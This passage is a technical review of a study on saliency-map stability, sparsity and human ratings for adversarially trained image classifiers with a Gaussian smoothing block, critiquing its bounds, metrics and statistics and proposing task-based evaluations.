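max |H″| ‖w‖² ‖x′ − x‖

With weights of (3, 4), ‖w‖² is 25. The second derivative of softplus with β = 1 is at most 1/4, so if the image moves by 0.01, the gradient changes by at most 0.25 × 25 × 0.01 = 0.0625. The gradient's norm is 2.5 where w·x is 0, so the change there is at most 2.5 per cent.

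The proof requires an activation function with a second derivative everywhere, which ReLU does not have. With the same weights and ReLU, moving an image by 0.0004 can change w·x from −0.001 to 0.001, which makes the gradient jump from (0, 0) to (3, 4). The jump would be just as large for an even smaller step, so no fixed multiple of the distance can bound it. The bound therefore does not cover standard ResNets, which the researchers use in two of their three experiments. Dombrowski and colleagues (2020) extend their own result to ReLU by treating the second derivative as an infinitely narrow spike at the kink, and their theorem covers networks with many layers.

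A one-layer model is also a poor guide to how stable a saliency map looks, because its rescaled map never changes unless the gradient becomes zero. The bound limits only how much the map's overall strength can change, but the attacks on deep networks moved the high scores to other pixels.

For integrated gradients, Bhusal and colleagues derive a similar bound with an extra term, max |H′| ‖w‖ ‖x′ − x‖. This term remains even if the model is linear, because integrated gradients multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, which changes with the image.

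### Smoothing inside an adversarially trained network

The researchers' remedy is a small block near the start of the network, where the image has been turned into feature maps, which are grids that record where particular patterns appear. The block blurs each map with a three-by-three Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred maps using learned weights, and adds the result to the original maps, so later layers still have access to fine detail. The researchers then train the network with the block in place, using ordinary adversarial training.

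The study covers Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. The table gives the percentage accuracy of each network.

| Data | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST, normal images | 89.9 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| Fashion MNIST, under attack | 9.5 | 67.7 | 66.8 |
| CIFAR-10, normal images | 90.9 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
| CIFAR-10, under attack | 4.8 | 54.3 | 53.9 |
| ImageNette, normal images | 96.3 | 70.8 | 66.6 |
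| ImageNette, under attack | 1.6 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

On ImageNette, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 25.5 percentage points, and smoothing lowered it by another 4.2. The two networks were inaccurate and still easy to fool, so their maps are weak evidence of how successful robust training would affect maps of larger photographs.

### Stability measured by SSIM and ROS

For each dataset, Bhusal and colleagues measured the maps on 1,000 images that all three networks classified correctly. They measured sparsity with the Gini index and stability with two metrics.

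The first, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the map of an image with the map of a noisy copy that gets the same prediction. For two matching patches a and b, it is

(2μₐμ_b + c₁)(2σₐb + c₂) / [(μₐ² + μ_b² + c₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + c₂)]

where μ is a patch's average, σ² its variance, σₐb the covariance of the two patches, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the whole map is the average over patches, and identical maps score 1. If two patches have the same average and variance, the formula reduces to roughly the correlation between them.

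Ordinary networks had the lowest SSIM on all three datasets. Adversarial training raised it, and smoothing raised it further, most clearly on ImageNette and with stronger noise. Part of this increase may come from sparsity. Where both maps are almost empty, the constants in the SSIM formula dominate and the patch scores close to 1, so maps with large empty areas can look stable even when their few bright pixels change.

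The second measure is relative output stability (ROS). It compares the change in the map φ with the change in the logits z, and takes the worst case over nearby images x′ with the same predicted class:

max over x′ of ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / max(‖z(x) − z(x′)‖, c)

The division by φ(x) is pixel by pixel, and c is a small constant. Lower values are better. In the table of results, "smoothed" means adversarial training with the smoothing block.

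| Map | Gini, ordinary | Gini, adversarial | Gini, smoothed | ROS, ordinary | ROS, adversarial | ROS, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST, plain gradient | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette, plain gradient | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Fashion MNIST, integrated gradients | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
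| CIFAR-10, integrated gradients | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| ImageNette, integrated gradients | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

Adversarial training made every type of map sparser but always worsened ROS. Smoothing improved ROS somewhat but never restored it to the ordinary network's value, and the improvement was tiny for plain gradients on CIFAR-10.

Bhusal and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between sparsity and stability. But ROS divides the relative change in the map by the change in the logits, so it can rise because the map changes more or because the logits change less. Suppose a map's two scores go from (2, 1) to (2.2, 0.9). The relative changes are 0.1 and −0.1, with a norm of 0.14. If the logits change by 0.5, ROS is 0.28, but if they change by only 0.1, it is 1.41. Adversarial training is meant to make the outputs change less, so it can worsen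 ROS even if the maps become more stable. That would reconcile ROS with the SSIM results.

Sparse maps are also at a disadvantage because they contain many scores close to zero, where a small change is a large relative change. A pixel whose score goes from 0.001 to 0.003 contributes a relative change of 2, while one that goes from 1 to 1.002 contributes 0.002, although both scores rose by 0.002. Reporting the change in the map and the change in the logits separately would show how much of the trade-off is real.

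The size of the effect is uncertain too. The Gaussian-smoothed CIFAR-10 network has an ROS of 4.36 for integrated gradients in the main results but 4.16 in the comparison of filters. This gap of 0.20 is almost as large as the deterioration of 0.23 from adversarial training, and with the lower figure the smoothed network would score better than the ordinary one. The tables don't include the spread between training runs, which would help to judge such differences.

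Other filters gave mixed results. On ImageNette, averaging or taking the median of neighbouring values lowered ROS for plain gradients to 2.52 and 2.55, better than the ordinary network's 2.74. On Fashion MNIST, the median filter also beat the ordinary network for plain gradients, with an ROS of 10.01, but it raised ROS for integrated gradients to 11.94, worse than adversarial training alone. Moving the Gaussian block deeper into the CIFAR-10 network slightly increased sparsity and slightly worsened ROS. None of these comparisons includes an ordinarily trained network with a smoothing block, so it is unclear whether the block needs adversarial training.

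The faithfulness results, measured by ROAD, are similarly uneven. The ROAD score is the average drop in the network's output as the highest-ranked pixels are removed, so higher is better.

| Map | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST, plain gradient | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, plain gradient | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette, plain gradient | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
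| Fashion MNIST, integrated gradients | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, integrated gradients | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| ImageNette, integrated gradients | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Adversarial training improved three of the six scores. Smoothing gave its largest gain for plain gradients on ImageNette. However, Song and colleagues had found that blurring a map improves its ROAD result without adding information about the network, so a smoother map could score better for the same reason. The networks may also differ in how well they tolerate missing pixels, which would change the score even if their maps were equally good.

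### Ratings by 65 people

Bhusal and colleagues then showed plain gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student was asked to rate 60 maps, one from each of the three networks for each of 20 images from Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. The maps appeared in random order, without the network's name. Students rated their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): "The explanation provides sufficient information to understand the model's decision" and "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification". At the end, they saw the three maps of an image side by side and chose the most comprehensible.

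| Training | Sufficient information | Trust | Chosen as most comprehensible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15 |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27 |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58 |

Adversarial training accounted for most of the improvement in the ratings, including nearly all of the improvement in trust. Smoothing mattered more when people compared the maps directly. Even the best maps scored only slightly above 3, the middle of the scale, so participants were less dissatisfied with them but still not convinced.

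The paper's p-values, the largest about 3 in 100 billion, probably overstate the certainty of its results. The analysis of variance, a test for differences between group averages, appears to treat every rating as independent, although the same people gave many of them. The published statistics are also consistent with 840 ratings per statement, whereas 65 people rating 60 maps each would have given 3,900. A better analysis would probably still find the preference for the cleaner maps, which is large, but it might not find the 0.06-point difference in trust between the two adversarially trained networks.

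These ratings measure how people feel about a map. Participants who wrote that a smoothed map "better matches the object" were judging whether the object was recognisable, and they might have liked an edge map as much. The study didn't include edge maps as a control, and participants didn't have to predict what the network would do or find its mistakes.

On both datasets, the smoothed network makes about twice as many mistakes on normal images as the ordinary one (19.2 per cent against 9.1 on CIFAR-10), yet participants trusted its classifications more. Someone worried about attacks could have good reason to prefer the smoothed network, but the statement participants rated was about the classification in front of them. A clear map may therefore make people more confident in a less accurate model.

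### Tasks in place of ratings

A task with a checkable answer would measure what people learn from a map. For example, a researcher could show people a photograph and its map, describe a change such as a new background, and ask whether the network's answer will change, then run the network on the altered photograph to check. A map that outlines a gazelle would mislead people if the network relied on the grass. The 2017 pilot study with 11 people came closer to this than a rating scale does, because participants named plausible answers for altered digits. However, they saw no maps.

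Another task is to decide whether a prediction is right. If 80 of 100 predictions are correct, a participant who trusts all of them scores 80 per cent without looking at the maps. Using equal numbers of right and wrong predictions removes this advantage and makes networks of different accuracy easier to compare. Without class names, some photographs would be too hard to judge and others too easy, so participants should see the predicted class and judge it both with and without the map.

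Researchers could also plant a known flaw by training a network on images in which a small watermark reveals the class, then ask people to identify what the network relies on from its saliency maps. Training for smoother gradients could remove the dependence on the watermark, so the researchers would need to check that each network still uses it before comparing the maps.

In all these tasks, people's results depend on the network as well as on the map. Suppose people correctly predict 60 per cent of an ordinary network's answers without a map and 65 per cent with one, and 75 per cent of a robust network's answers without a map and 76 per cent with one. The robust network is easier to predict, perhaps because it relies more on shape, but its map adds only one percentage point, while the ordinary network's map adds five. Testing people only with maps would show an 11-point lead for the robust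 network and make its clearer map seem more helpful, even though the lead was 15 points without maps.
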